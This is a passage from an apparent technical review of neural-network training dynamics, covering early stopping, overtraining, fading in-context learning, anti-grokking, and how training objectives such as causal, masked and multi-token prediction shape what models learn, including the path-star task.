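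Early stopping can therefore leave a network with an ability that does not appear in ordinary use. To prevent the ability from forming, a developer would have to stop training before any known method can bring it out, which may be well before the usual tests show any sign of it.

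## When longer training does harm

A network can lack an ability because training stopped too soon or because it went on too long. In linear regression, for example, extra training steps end up fitting noise. Researchers have since found that some networks learn a useful method and later lose it, and that some language models become harder to fine-tune the longer they train.

### Early stopping as regularisation

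Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, and training lowers the average squared error. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies gradient descent on this problem with infinitely small steps, which makes the training time t continuous.

Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. In data on people's height and arm length, for example, most of the variation runs from small people to large ones, and much less runs from short arms to long arms at a given height. Let L be the variance of the inputs along one of these directions (in the mathematics, an eigenvalue). If b* is the weight that best fits the training data in that direction, the current weight b changes at the rate

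db/dt = L(b* − b)

A weight that starts at zero therefore reaches b*(1 − e⁻ᴸᵗ) by time t, so training has fitted the fraction 1 − e⁻ᴸᵗ of that direction.

Ridge regression instead trains to the end but adds a penalty, λ times the squared size of the weights. It fits the fraction L/(L + λ). With λ = 1/t, the two methods give similar results:

| Variance L | Fraction fitted by gradient descent at t = 10 | Fraction fitted by ridge regression with λ = 0.1 |
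|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Early stopping and ridge regression both fit nearly all of the strong direction and little of the weak one, so early stopping acts as a form of regularisation. Ali and colleagues proved that, for any inputs, the expected error in the weights from stopping at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t.

Leaving the weak directions unfitted helps only if they contain little real pattern. Let S be the part of the correct output's variance that comes from one direction. Let N be the variance of the noise in the training outputs divided by the number of examples. If new inputs vary in the same way as the training inputs, the formulas of Ali and colleagues imply that this direction adds

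S e⁻²ᴸᵗ + N(1 − e⁻ᴸᵗ)²

to the expected prediction error. The first term is real pattern that training has yet to fit, and it shrinks with time. The second is noise that training has fitted, and it grows. With N = 0.01, three directions would add these amounts:

| Direction | No training | t = 10 | Unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (L = 1), much real pattern (S = 1) | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
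| Weak (L = 0.01), little real pattern (S = 0.002) | 0.002 | 0.0017 | 0.010 |
| Weak (L = 0.01), much real pattern (S = 1) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

If the weak direction holds little real pattern, stopping at t = 10 avoids most of the error that noise would add. If it holds a lot, stopping then misses most of that pattern. The network learns the direction at the same speed in both cases, so stopping at a given time leaves the same fraction unlearned. Without noise (N = 0), longer training always reduces the error.

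### Simple patterns first

Neural networks, though nonlinear, also tend to learn simple patterns first. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that image classifiers start with an essentially linear rule and add complexity as training continues.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, measured how long the simple stage lasts. They made artificial copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a ResNet-18 classifier on each copy from the same starting weights, and tested it on real photographs. The crudest copy kept only each class's average image and the way pairs of pixels vary together. For about 50 steps, the network trained on this copy was as accurate as one trained on real photographs, so the latter seems to have gained nothing from the photographs' finer structure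 during that time. With two more realistic copies, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real photographs and testing on altered ones. They changed the pixel averages and the pairwise relationships between pixels in one class to match those of another, leaving the original object largely in place. After 1,024 of 65,536 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the altered pictures to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% for guessing. By the end of training, this figure had often fallen below 10%. A network stopped near step 1,000 would therefore have relied much more on these crude statistics than one trained to the end.

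Language models follow a similar order. Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text. The first kept the usual frequencies of tokens but put them in random order, and the second also kept the usual frequencies of neighbouring pairs. They measured the loss on both kinds throughout the training of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models reached their lowest loss on the random-order text first and on the paired text slightly later, mostly between steps 64 and 256. Their loss on both then rose until about step 1,000.

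In the larger models, the loss on nonsense text later fell again. Belrose and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to estimate the frequencies from earlier parts of the same text, though their evidence is a correlation in timing. In the smallest models, the loss rose again late in training, perhaps because more complex features had displaced the simple ones. This harm matters little in itself, but the result shows that a language model can get worse at one kind of prediction while it improves at ordinary text.

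### Noisy labels

A wrong label is a pattern that applies to a single example, so a network that learns widely shared patterns first should fit wrong labels last. This is the usual argument for early stopping when some labels are wrong. The cats-and-dogs experiments in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* suggest that the argument holds only for some networks. Small or shallow networks became worse at recognising new pictures as they memorised random labels. Large, deep networks did best after they had memorised every random label, so stopping them early brought no visible gain. This remained true with other losses, learning-rate schedules and noise levels.

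The same paper works out when stopping helps in a simpler model, called a kernel method. To make a prediction, this compares a new input with every training example, using a measure of similarity that stays fixed during training. In the model, a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow one linear rule. The similarity measure has two parts. One, with strength r, lets the model learn the shared rule. The other, with strength m, lets it adjust its answer to each training example separately, with little effect on new inputs. Stopping early helps only if

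r/m > 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold on the right-hand side is about 1.03 when 10% of labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. If r/m is below the threshold, the model can absorb wrong labels through the separate adjustments, and its error on new inputs falls until the end of training. If r/m is above it, fitting the wrong labels eventually distorts the shared rule. The amount of data affects how much stopping helps, but not the threshold. For the kernel plotted in the paper, stopping helps by a few tenths of a percentage point.

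For a kernel above the threshold, training to the end with a well-chosen ridge penalty gives a lower error than stopping early at any point. The theory doesn't explain why large networks behave like kernels at or below the threshold, because a network's features change during training, unlike a kernel's.

Labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a two-layer network trained on labels from a weaker, linear model. The artificial data contained easy and hard signals, and the linear model could do no better than chance on examples with only hard signals.

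With abundant data, the two-layer network provably reaches nearly zero error on the true labels while still disagreeing with some of its teacher's labels. In experiments, training it until it agreed with all of them raised its error back to about the teacher's level. With scarcer data, the network could fit every wrong label and still do almost perfectly on new examples, as long as the dataset was not too small. The harm therefore came from training to zero loss on plentiful data with systematic mistakes. Correct labels for the hard examples would be the obvious remedy.

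### When the error falls twice

Chou and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures and saw epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls a second time after rising. A patience rule that stops training during the rise would miss the second improvement.

The formula for linear regression shows one way such a pattern can arise. Suppose N = 0.5 and the data have two directions, one fast (L = 1, S = 1) and one slow (L = 0.001, S = 2). Their combined error is 3 before training and changes as follows:

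| Training time | Fast direction | Slow direction | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

Between times 1 and 10, training fits noise in the fast direction before it has learned much of the slow one. By time 1,000, the gains in the slow direction far outweigh that damage. If a higher learning rate in the slow direction made training fit both at the same speed, the total error would fall and rise only once. Reducing the noise would also shrink the temporary rise.

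This example shows that two directions and some noise are enough to produce the pattern, but the pattern may have other causes in deep networks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* cites epoch-wise double descent as evidence that the harm from late training depends on a network's size and how it is trained. A rising test error therefore does not reliably predict the effect of much longer training, especially with noisy labels.

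### Different results at the same training loss

Networks that fit their training data equally well can differ in how well they generalise. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) studied how generalisation depends on feature learning strength, or how much a network's internal features change during training. They controlled this strength with the same output constant that Kumar and colleagues used to study lazy and rich learning. A smaller constant means stronger feature learning.

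Researchers trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared only settings in which every run passed 99% training accuracy. Test accuracy was highest at an intermediate strength. For one network on CIFAR-100, tuning only the learning rate gave a peak test accuracy of 53.57%. Also reducing the output constant to 1/16 raised the peak to 59.76%, but reducing it further lowered test accuracy. In an experiment with generated pictures of dogs, choosing the right strength mattered more when the pictures varied in more ways.

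To explain this, Yeom and colleagues analysed a two-layer network trained until it reached a given training loss. When feature learning is very strong, training has two phases. First, the weights turn towards certain directions while the loss barely falls. Then the margins grow and the loss drops. If the first phase lasts too long, the weights line up too closely with directions set by the particular training examples, which Yeom and colleagues call over-alignment. If feature learning is too weak, the network overfits instead.

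Stronger feature learning usually takes more steps to reach the same training loss. In this setting, a longer run can therefore generalise worse than a shorter one that stops at the same loss. The cause is the scale of the output, which a developer can tune like the learning rate. The proof covers only artificial data with two well-separated classes, so the evidence for practical networks comes from the image experiments.

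### In-context learning that fades

Longer training can raise a network's error rate on a task it was trained for. It can also make the network lose an entire way of solving problems, such as in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. For example, a language model learns in context when it sees a few made-up words with their translations and then uses them correctly.

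Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on pictures of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled pictures, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

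The test for in-context learning gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each input, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then fell back, while accuracy on a separate test of memorised labels slowly rose. The network got all of its training examples right, and its training loss was still falling. An earlier study with the same set-up saw no decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Most of the new runs were set to last 50 million steps.

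Singh and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy loss drives the change. A transformer spreads its attention over several positions, so it never picks out the matching picture perfectly, and some probability may go to wrong labels. Memorised labels could then lower the loss slightly further, even though both methods give the right answer. This is a conjecture, but it fits the fact that cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a network grows more confident, even after every answer is correct.

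Several changes affected how long in-context learning lasted:

- Deeper networks showed no consistent benefit, while wider ones lost the ability more slowly.
- With more characters to memorise, the decline was slower.
- When some characters were moderately more common than others, as words are in ordinary language, in-context learning peaked much later. When the imbalance was extreme, it never appeared.
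- A penalty on the size of the weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether in the time tested, but the network then memorised few or no labels. A penalty that was too strong brought the decline back.

The penalty result suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorising does. Singh and colleagues therefore describe the disappearance of in-context learning as roughly the opposite of grokking, in which a general method replaces memorisation.

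In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer version with two labelled pictures in each input. In-context learning gave way to a mixed method, in which the network remembered which label belonged to each character but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the input. They tracked the change by swapping the two labels, so that a network relying on the input would give the swapped label and one relying on memory would give the original. Answers shifted from the swapped label to the original between roughly 3 million and 20 million training examples.

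The two methods used many of the same parts of the network. The second layer, which found the relevant label and copied it to the output, barely changed during the switch. The first layer stopped passing on information about the previous item and began processing each item by itself. This sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When memorising was impossible, a new network made little progress for a long time. But when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data, it quickly learned to use context.

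This suggested a remedy that needs neither early stopping nor a weight penalty. In the original task, the network had to match two different drawings of the same character. When the researchers made the two drawings identical, in-context learning no longer faded, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model either. The loss of in-context learning therefore depended on training data that gave memorising a slight advantage.

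Neither study tested large language models. Singh and colleagues suggest that the huge vocabulary and many rare words of ordinary text may explain why no one had reported the effect in such models by 2023. A developer watching only training loss and accuracy would not notice in-context learning disappearing, because neither measure showed a problem in these experiments.

### Anti-grokking

Longer training can also make a network less accurate on new examples of the task it is training on. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for up to 10 million steps, without weight decay. Training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. As in ordinary grokking, test accuracy climbed later, peaking at about a million steps. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They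 named this collapse anti-grokking.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, report that test accuracy also collapsed in a transformer trained on modular addition. They describe both collapses as a return to chance, but this overstates the collapse on the digits, where accuracy stayed above the 10% or so expected from guessing.

To look for a cause, they shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the result with what random numbers would produce. Shuffling should destroy any structure, so a large deviation means the layer contains a few abnormally large weights. These deviations, which they call correlation traps, became more numerous as test accuracy fell. In the digit network, some corresponded to a memorised training example. The check would be useful as a warning because it needs no test data. So far, however, the main evidence that the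 traps cause the collapse is that the two appear together.

With weight decay, the digit network's test accuracy dipped slightly and then levelled off, so the severe collapse seems to require very long training without weight decay. But in Chou and Hoang's odd-or-even task, many networks trained with stronger weight decay learned the true rule and then lost it. Prakash and Martin used two tasks known for producing grokking, so it is unclear how often ordinary training leads to a collapse like this.

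### Pretraining that makes fine-tuning harder

Language models are usually trained further after pretraining, before they are put into use, and longer pretraining can make this later training less successful. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions.

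Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with AI assistants, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

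The harm depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining continued to improve its performance on images but made the fine-tuned model worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

A model with seven billion weights showed no such decline after 3 trillion tokens. It had trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have trained long enough for its size. A common recommendation for using computing power efficiently is about 20 tokens per weight, but developers often use far more to get better small models. Llama-3-8B, for instance, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

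The OLMo-1B comparison has a weakness. Both copies came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in final learning rate as well as in the number of tokens they were trained on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

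Springer and colleagues then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more this noise raised its loss on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. They call this progressive sensitivity. At first, pretraining improves a model faster than its sensitivity grows, so longer pretraining still gives a better model after noise or fine-tuning. Past a certain point, the growing damage outweighs the improvement.

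A simple linear network shows why sensitivity might grow. It learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and each new feature adds to the error that noise causes. If the network has d inputs and outputs and the noise has variance γ², learning a feature of strength σ makes the disturbed network worse whenever σ is less than 2dγ². For example, if 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.1 lowers the original network's loss by 0.01 but raises the disturbed network's expected loss by at least (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.04. More noise raises this threshold, so the disturbed network starts getting worse earlier in training.

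This suggests changing the weights less during fine-tuning, by lowering the learning rate or penalizing large departures from the pretrained weights. Both can delay the harm, but they can also leave the model worse at the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on the new task for each model, longer pretraining still eventually increased the loss on web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and the loss on the new task for two.

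## How the objective changes what is learned at equal accuracy

Longer training can add or remove abilities without changing accuracy on familiar data, and so can a different training objective. Two networks trained with different objectives on the same data for the same number of steps can reach the same accuracy but differ in their other abilities.

### Five objectives for one grammar task

Ahuja and colleagues, who found two competing rules inside one question-forming network, also compared training objectives. As before, the training examples fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. One example is the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", then a marker that requests a question, then "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" With punctuation and the marker, this makes 21 tokens, and the question is the last 10. The five objectives differ in which of these tokens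 the network has to predict:

| Objective | What enters the loss | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every token, predicted from the tokens before it | All 21 tokens |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Only the output; one part of the network reads the statement and another writes the question | The last 10 tokens |
| Prefix language modelling | Only the output; a single network reads and writes | The last 10 tokens |
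| Classification | One choice among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" for the question's first word | "does" |
| Cloze completion | Blanks in the question, wherever it has an auxiliary or the statement had one | "does", nothing, "do" |

The comparison also covered German question formation, tense inflection, passive formation and simple agreement. In the passive task, the network turns active sentences into passive ones. For "The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", the hierarchical rule moves the object, "orangutans", to the front, while the linear rule moves the second noun, "yak". In the agreement task, the network continues "my zebra by the yaks" with either "swims" or "swim". Ahuja and colleagues left out sequence-to-sequence training on agreement and cloze completion on passives because those combinations made little sense.

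Ahuja and colleagues trained five networks, each from a different random seed, for every combination of objective and task, running most tasks for 300,000 steps. Every objective reached close to 100% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence, except that classification did slightly worse on agreement. On new structures, only language modelling did well on all five tasks. Its average on English questions was about 75%, because some seeds reached 100% and others fell short. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense inflection, though Ahuja and colleagues suspect that those networks had not really learned the hierarchical rule. Prefix language modelling did well on passives.

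These results suggest that transformers in earlier studies may also have followed the linear rule because of their training objectives. Those studies stopped training early, but they also used sequence-to-sequence objectives, whereas Murty and colleagues, who discovered structural grokking, trained on every token. Long training alone was not enough, since most of the other objectives still failed after 300,000 steps.

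The effect also appeared in a recurrent network, which learned the hierarchical rule for questions with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training. When Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads of the transformers, no other objective matched language modelling on English questions. The closest was a 12-layer prefix model with causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. It averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds reached 100%. On German questions and passives, some causal prefix models did as well as language modelling.

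A causal prefix model differs from a language model only in leaving the statement out of the loss, so comparing the two best isolates the effect of the objective. Predicting the statement seems to help, but it is not always necessary. The comparison with sequence-to-sequence training is less controlled because those transformers had a separate encoder and 25 million weights instead of 18 million.

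Qin and colleagues traced the hierarchical rule to the center-embedded statements that the network has to copy. This may explain why predicting the input helps. If the loss covers only the output, the network can copy such a statement word by word without having to predict the words when they first appear, as it must when the loss also covers the input.

### Simplicity and whole sentences

Moving the first auxiliary is a simple way to get one word right. Ahuja and colleagues propose that the hierarchical rule becomes the simpler account once the network has to model the whole sentence. They tested this idea on the agreement task by writing several grammars and scoring each with Bayes' rule:

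p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

The prior p(G) is higher for a grammar G with fewer symbols and rules. The likelihood p(D | G) is higher when the grammar predicts the data D well. Their larger dataset had 120 types of sentence, and the grammars' scores, as logarithms, were:

| Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
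| A list of every sentence type | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The linear grammar fits the sentences slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38. The list fits best but is far too long. The hierarchical grammar therefore has the best combined score for fit and length.

With only 12 sentence types, the grammar that lets any word follow any other scored highest, at −172, compared with −203 for the hierarchical grammar and −220 for the linear one. Transformers trained as language models showed a matching pattern. They chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly every time after training on sentences of 120 types, but showed no preference for the hierarchical or the linear rule after training on the same number of sentences of only 12 types. Language modelling therefore favours the hierarchical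 rule only when the data are varied enough.

The grammars' ranking held under many changes to the prior. But the evidence comes from two datasets for one task, and it shows that simplicity and generalisation are correlated, not that one causes the other. Ahuja and colleagues did the calculation only for language modelling, so it does not directly test why the other objectives fail.

### Class separation and transfer in vision

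Image classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in transfer, the use of what a network learned on one task for another. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses, using eight runs for each. They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on their final features for each of eight other image collections. The table shows five of the losses and three of the collections:

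| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Dishes | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid (a separate yes-or-no question for each class) | 77.9% | 0.43 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Cosine softmax (scores depend on angles, not lengths) | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
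| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Class separation is

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class)/(average distance overall)

where distance depends on the angle between two images' features. With ordinary cross-entropy, two images of the same class are on average about 65% as far apart as two images in general. With squared error, they are only about 15% as far apart.

Ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for most of the other datasets. A network that gives all sports cars nearly the same features can still classify them correctly on ImageNet, but it loses the details needed to tell car models apart. Pet breeds were an exception, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

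Another experiment changed only the temperature of the cosine softmax, the number that divides the network's scores before they are converted into probabilities. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. The data, the architecture and the rest of the loss were the same, so this is strong evidence that the objective caused the difference.

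More separation between classes can improve accuracy when the classes stay the same. On sketches of ImageNet objects, networks trained with cosine softmax reached 24.8% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for ordinary cross-entropy. Kornblith and colleagues describe highly separated features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. The effect resembles neural collapse, but it appeared while the networks still misclassified 6–8% of their training images.

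A poorly chosen objective made these details unavailable in the final features, but fine-tuning could still recover them. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on each new collection, average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. The networks' earlier layers were very similar whatever the loss, and only the last few layers differed much.

Self-supervised objectives take their targets from the data instead of from class labels. In contrastive learning, for example, the network has to match two altered copies of one picture and tell them apart from copies of other pictures. Photographs of two different sports cars count as different examples, so the objective encourages the network to keep the details that separate them, while training with the label "sports car" encourages it to discard them. The network can still discard anything that the alterations change.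 If they change the colours, for instance, colour no longer helps to match the copies. Self-supervised training has a similar trade-off. Kornblith and colleagues cite work in which the settings with the best accuracy on the contrastive task did not give the best features for classification.

### Masked and causal prediction

Most large language models learn by causal prediction, predicting each token from the ones before it. In masked prediction, the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, as in "The cat ___ on the mat". Researchers usually compare the two at equal data or computation rather than at equal accuracy.

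Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, pretrained models on 168 billion tokens. The models had about 5 billion weights, except for the encoder-decoders, which read the input with one part and write the output with another and had 11 billion. Straight after pretraining, a causal model did best, averaging 44.2% on a broad set of tasks where guessing gives 32.9%. Wang and colleagues left masked models out of this test because such models are not suited to answering prompts directly. After they fine-tuned every model on many tasks written as prompts, an encoder-decoder pretrained with masked prediction did best.

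The result depends on more than the objective. For the same computation, causal prediction computes a loss on every token, while masked prediction computes one on only about 18%. Masked prediction did much worse in a model that processed text only from left to right. Much of what a model learned under one objective carried over to the other. After masked pretraining, a model needed 105 billion tokens of causal training to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached in 168 billion.

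*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that two models can predict text about equally well and still perform differently on tasks. It compared causal models with encoder-decoders trained to predict the second half of a text from the first. An encoder-decoder with 8 billion weights had a similar loss on held-out text to a causal model with 4 billion, but was far worse at tasks presented with a few examples or none. After fine-tuning on instructions, the encoder-decoders matched or beat the causal models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unsuitable prompts, rather than a missing ability, may explain the poor scores without examples. The models differed in both objective and architecture, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

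*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models with 17 million to one billion weights on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair had the same data, size and training recipe, and differed only in their objective and the direction in which they could read. Masked models were better at classifying and retrieving text, and causal models were better at generating it. A masked model with 400 million weights beat a causal one with a billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the causal model received extra training in filling in masked tokens (50 billion tokens in most of these experiments).

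Which objective looks better can also depend on when training stops. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models and fine-tuned them for tasks such as classification and question answering. In their 42,000-step runs, causal models were ahead on these two tasks until about step 10,000, after which masked models caught up and usually overtook them. For labelling individual words, such as names, causal models stayed ahead to the end.

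With the same total number of steps, models trained on causal prediction for the first quarter and masked prediction for the rest reliably outperformed models trained only on masked prediction. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a period of causal training in the middle of masked training.

This seems to conflict with what Weller and colleagues found, but their second training stage was much shorter relative to the first. They trained their models on about 2 trillion tokens, then switched objective for about 50 billion more, or 2.5% as many. In the longest continued runs by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the masked stage was about half as long as the causal stage before it. A short second stage may not be enough to undo the effects of a very long first one.

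### The path-star task

A network trained by causal prediction can fail even on new examples of its training task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a route-finding puzzle on a path-star graph, which has several arms extending from a central node. The network receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the start (the centre) and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path.

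Suppose the two arms are 7→3→9→5 and 7→8→2→6, and the goal is 5. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 5. The puzzle is easy backwards: only 9 leads to 5, only 3 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 3. In ordinary training, however, the network predicts each token with the correct earlier part of the answer in view, which is called teacher forcing. The failure then develops in stages:

1. To predict 9, the network sees the 3 before it and looks up the connection that starts with 3. The same trick gives 5. Neither step requires any planning.
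2. The network soon gets these tokens right, so they add almost nothing to the loss. Only the choice between 3 and 8 remains.
3. To make that choice, the network has to trace the path back from the goal. The loss no longer guides the separate steps, because it depends only on whether the final choice is right. If each of five steps could be any of 10 operations, there would be 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them would do no better than a guess.
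4. The network memorises the first choice for each training graph. On a new graph it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick in the first stage the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. They tested for it by placing a randomly chosen first node in the answer. On most graphs, the networks then followed the arm starting at that node nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

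They tried two remedies. "Teacherless" training replaces the earlier part of the answer with uninformative tokens, so the network has to work out the whole path from the graph. The other remedy keeps ordinary training but writes the path backwards. They trained on 200,000 graphs, and the table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, found the whole path on new ones:

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Teacherless | Backwards |
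|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, path of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, path of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, path of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 arms, path of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

Accuracy per token would hide this failure. On the five-arm graph, four of the five tokens are easy to predict when the network sees the correct earlier tokens. A network that guesses the remaining token would therefore get 84% of tokens right but only 20% of whole paths.

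Under ordinary training, a small transformer trained from scratch failed in the same way as Mamba, a different kind of network, so the problem is not specific to one architecture. Writing the path backwards solved the problem without changing the objective, so the objective alone is not the cause. Teacherless training worked only for the small transformer on the easiest graph. It failed otherwise because the networks could not fit even the training data.

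Stopping training too early does not seem to cause this failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the models that took less compute for up to 500 epochs to rule out grokking. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) tracked accuracy on each token during training and found that accuracy on the first choice kept rising for training graphs but stayed at chance for new ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that such models can represent a solution, but does not settle whether training with teacher forcing can ever find it.

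Several 2025 papers solved the task by making the model predict more than the next token:

- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the model to predict its own next internal state as well. It solved close to 100% of graphs of every shape tested.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a loss for the order in which later tokens will appear. Of the objectives it compares, only this one gave perfect accuracy with five arms and paths of length five.
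- *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) inserts extra tokens that have to predict tokens further ahead. With this change, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large solved the task.

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps teacher forcing but adds the missing information to the training data by inserting a later part of the path into the text as a subgoal.

Bachmann and Nagarajan expect similar trouble when a writer has to plan a later part of a text, such as a plot twist, before writing the beginning. They have not shown this, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the failure. They did not test very large models, and a model that had already learned to trace paths step by step might avoid the failure.

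### Predicting several tokens at once

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models on ordinary code and text to predict the next n tokens at each position, rather than only the next one. Each model had a shared body and a separate output layer for each of the n tokens. For every output layer they added, they removed a layer from the body, so models with different n had the same number of weights. After training, they could discard all the output layers except the one for the next token.

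On code, the benefit grew with model size. The smallest models did worse than ordinary ones, while a model with 13 billion weights solved 17% more problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, solved 33.8% of MBPP at the first attempt with n = 4 and 30.7% with n = 8, compared with 30.0% for next-token prediction.

Longer training reduced the advantage. After a trillion tokens, or four passes over the data, the gap was 2.4 percentage points on MBPP and had disappeared on HumanEval, another programming test. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, predicting two tokens worked better than predicting one after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion. On multiple-choice questions, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four slightly lowered performance.

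In a controlled experiment, Gloeckle and colleagues found that the training objective affected how well small models learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They trained models on children's stories and tested them with made-up names of two tokens. When a name reappears, the model should predict its second token after seeing the first. Small models trained to predict only the next token learned this poorly or not at all, while those trained to predict the next two learned it much better. At 100 million weights, models learned induction equally well with either objective, so the objective affected how large a model had to be to learn it.

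*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* later found that three objectives that add predictions of further tokens all made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token, while predicting the next internal state did not.

### Diffusion models and repeated data

A diffusion language model learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens in text, and the share of tokens hidden varies across examples. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. When a passage repeats during training, different tokens are hidden, so the model rarely gets exactly the same prediction problem twice.

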